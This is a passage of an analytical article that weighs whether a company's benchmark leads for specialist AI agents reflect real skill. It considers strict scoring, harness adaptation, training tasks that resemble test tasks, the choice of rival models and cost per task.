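EnterpriseOps-Gym gives some evidence in the other direction, because strict scoring there made an improvement look smaller. *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) adapted only the harness around GPT-5.4 on part of that benchmark. The share of database checks passed rose by 38.3 points, from 34.5% to 72.8%, while the share of tasks completed, the stricter measure, rose by only 20.4 points, from 23.3% to 43.7%.

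The size of Noeri's leads more closely follows how much room the best rival left for improvement. Opus failed 81.5% of the LAB tasks, and Noeri's 22-point lead is 27% of that. The same calculation gives 23% for EnterpriseOps-Gym, 27% for AutomationBench and 24% for PRBench. Measured this way, the four leads are about the same size, even though PRBench gives partial credit. Opus had almost the same score on PRBench and AutomationBench, and Noeri's leads there are within about a point of each other. On the three benchmarks where Noeri had no lead, the best rival scored between 75% and 82%.

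Strict scoring may therefore matter mainly because it lowers every model's score and leaves more room for a specialist to improve. With only eight benchmarks, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

On business software tasks, many changes to the harness can raise a score without improving the model. In one example from *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the priority policy in a spreadsheet, rename the lower-priority meeting, and post both meetings' ID numbers to a team channel. Much of the difficulty is finding the right records, and the right functions among about 500 in 47 simulated applications. When Shepard and Salimans added hints about which functions to call, even the small model Claude Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% on the ordinary benchmark.

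Esakkiraja and colleagues, who work at ServiceNow, the company behind EnterpriseOps-Gym, automated the search for a better harness. A coding agent read records of failed tasks and proposed one change at a time, and the software kept a change only if it raised the score on tasks the coding agent couldn't see. One accepted change removed empty values that the server would have rejected. Others told the agent to use the simulation's date and gave it calculators for dates and sums. The researchers developed the harness with GPT-5.4, then used it unchanged with other models:

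| | Default harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench finance, Qwen3.6-27B | 48.2% | 75.5% |
| AutomationBench finance, GPT-5.5 | 59.6% | 84.9% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym IT service, Qwen3.6-27B | 18.2% | 38.8% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym IT service, GPT-5.5 | 37.8% | 48.5% |

A developer who gave the adapted harness only to Qwen could have reported a 15.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 on the finance tasks without training anything. When both models use the adapted harness, GPT-5.5 leads by 9.4 points. The finance score gives partial credit, so a gap this large can arise without strict scoring.

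Noeri leads on the same two benchmarks by 14.6 and 11.8 points, well within the range that a harness can produce. The harness is therefore the best-supported explanation for those two leads, though this doesn't prove that Noeri's gains came from the harness. Esakkiraja and colleagues used different models and only about 100 tasks from each benchmark.

**Training that matches the test.** Noeri says its gains hold on tasks the systems had never seen, under safeguards "built to make every result trustworthy". The published percentages are consistent with a test of 200 LAB tasks and 150 EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks, with each task run three times. LAB has about 1,250 public tasks and EnterpriseOps-Gym has 1,150 in total, so about a thousand from each would be left for training. If Noeri trained its systems on those, the training tasks were much like the test tasks.

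Unlike ordinary training, a loop that improves itself can also overfit by trying many versions of a system and keeping whichever scores best on the test. The final score will then be too high even if no version trained on a test task. Esakkiraja and colleagues guarded against this with three sets of tasks: one for proposing changes, a hidden one for choosing between them, and a third used only for the final measurement. On the third set, GPT-5.4 still gained 15.1 points on EnterpriseOps-Gym and 29.3 on the finance tasks.

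Developers can check for copied tasks too. *AssetForge* (2026), which generates practice tasks for business agents, compared its training data with all 600 public AutomationBench tasks and found no matches in wording, structure, records or meaning. Such a check can't rule out that the training taught conventions specific to the benchmark, such as where policy documents are often hidden.

Noeri's existing runs could provide much of the data needed to choose between these explanations. For the three full-pass benchmarks, Noeri could publish the average share of checks each system passed. If its lead on LAB shrank from 22 points to 3 on that measure, strict scoring would account for much of the 22-point lead.

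To measure its harness's effect, Noeri would have to run the untuned and tuned models in both the standard harness and its own. The four scores per benchmark would show what tuning and the harness each add, and whether the effect of one depends on the other, as it did for the software-repair model SWE-Lego. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol should also run in Noeri's harness and in one adapted to them with the same effort, because Harvey's tests showed that a harness built around one model can make another perform worse.

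New tasks by different authors would test how much the match between training and test tasks matters. AutomationBench's public leaderboard is already close to such a test, because it uses more than 600 private tasks, which Shepard and Salimans made harder in additional ways to discourage overfitting. If Noeri's lead held there, it would be better evidence of skill at office workflows than a lead on tasks that resemble the training set.

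### Which rivals, and at what effort

Noeri compared specialists with general models that had not been adapted to the tasks. That comparison fairly represents what many customers use now, but not the best they could do with a proprietary model. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Noeri's software works with both open-weight and proprietary models. The company grew out of a project in which its founders trained a small model to make better use of OpenAI's older models, and the combination beat GPT-5 on one research team's work. Noeri could therefore have adapted at least the harness around Opus 5.5.

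Noeri describes its two comparison models as the most widely used closed models but doesn't claim that they are the strongest, and stronger ones were available. Aleinikov (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra & Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5*, compared the prices of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 five days before Noeri published. Three days after Noeri's post, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of professional work and called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive".

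Opus 5.5 beat Anthropic's own Fable 5.1 on key tests of agents when it was released in September, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. But it may have been a weak opponent on LAB. Vals AI's autumn results on its version of that benchmark put Opus 5.5 about 18 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a gap almost as large as Noeri's lead over Opus. Noeri's charts include no Google model, although Gemini 4 Argon had also led Vals AI's broader index, *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, in early October. LAB rankings vary so much between testers that Gemini might have done worse in Noeri's set-up, but a claim to beat the best legal agents would need a comparison with it.

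The choice could matter on EnterpriseOps-Gym as well. Esakkiraja and colleagues quote outside scores of 48.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark's IT service tasks. The 12.6-point gap between these two older Claude models is almost as large as Noeri's lead over Opus 5.5.

Effort settings are a smaller problem. On AutomationBench, Opus rose from 40.2% at low effort to 56.0% at "xhigh", gaining 4 to 7 points with each step. Noeri tested it at a higher setting, "max", on EnterpriseOps-Gym, but the AutomationBench results stop at xhigh. Opus cost 34.8 cents per task at that setting, compared with 48.8 cents for the Kimi system that beat it, so it might have closed part of the gap with the same budget. On LAB, Noeri stopped at high effort, which it ran only once, but the step from medium to high had added just half a point.

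### The buyer's view

A company that needs one of these jobs done may not care whether the improvement came from the model, the harness or familiarity with the task. If a system completes more of the company's own tasks for less money, it is the better purchase. Some of Noeri's results are more impressive on cost than on accuracy:

| | Noeri system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| LAB | 40.5% at $0.92 per task | Opus, 18.5% at $6.40 |
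| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 50.4% at 2.1 cents | Opus, 35.8% at 38.8 cents |
| AutomationBench, DeepSeek system | 56.8% at 4.7 cents | Opus, 56.0% at 34.8 cents |
| MLCR | 79.3% at 0.5 cents | Opus, 79.9% at 14.7 cents |
| LabBench2 | 80.0% at 8.3 cents | Sol, 79.3% at 9.8 cents |

On medical records, Noeri's system scores within a point of Opus at about a thirtieth of the cost. On biology research, the savings over GPT-6.2 Sol are much smaller. On AutomationBench, a customer has to choose between a large saving and a large lead in accuracy, because the more accurate Kimi system costs more than Opus.

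Adapting a system also costs money upfront. If it costs $100,000, a law firm saving $5.48 per task over Opus, as on LAB, would recover that after about 18,000 tasks. A company saving 37 cents per task, as on EnterpriseOps-Gym, would need about 270,000. Better work would justify the cost sooner, but even the LAB system leaves about 60% of tasks incomplete by the benchmark's standard, so a lawyer would still have to check its output.

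Noeri promises customers on its product page, *The plural of intelligence*, that it will measure quality and cost on their own work, "not a public benchmark". That is the right test for a buyer. It should include the current proprietary model with a carefully adapted harness, since adapting the harness may be the cheapest improvement available.

A buyer also has to know which tasks fall outside the specialist's job. Noeri used the later release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for its LAB and PRBench systems. That model scored 5.8% on one of ARC Prize's tests of general reasoning, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4%. Adapting the model to legal or office tasks may not close that gap, so a company that sends unfamiliar requests to its specialist could get much worse answers than the benchmark results suggest.
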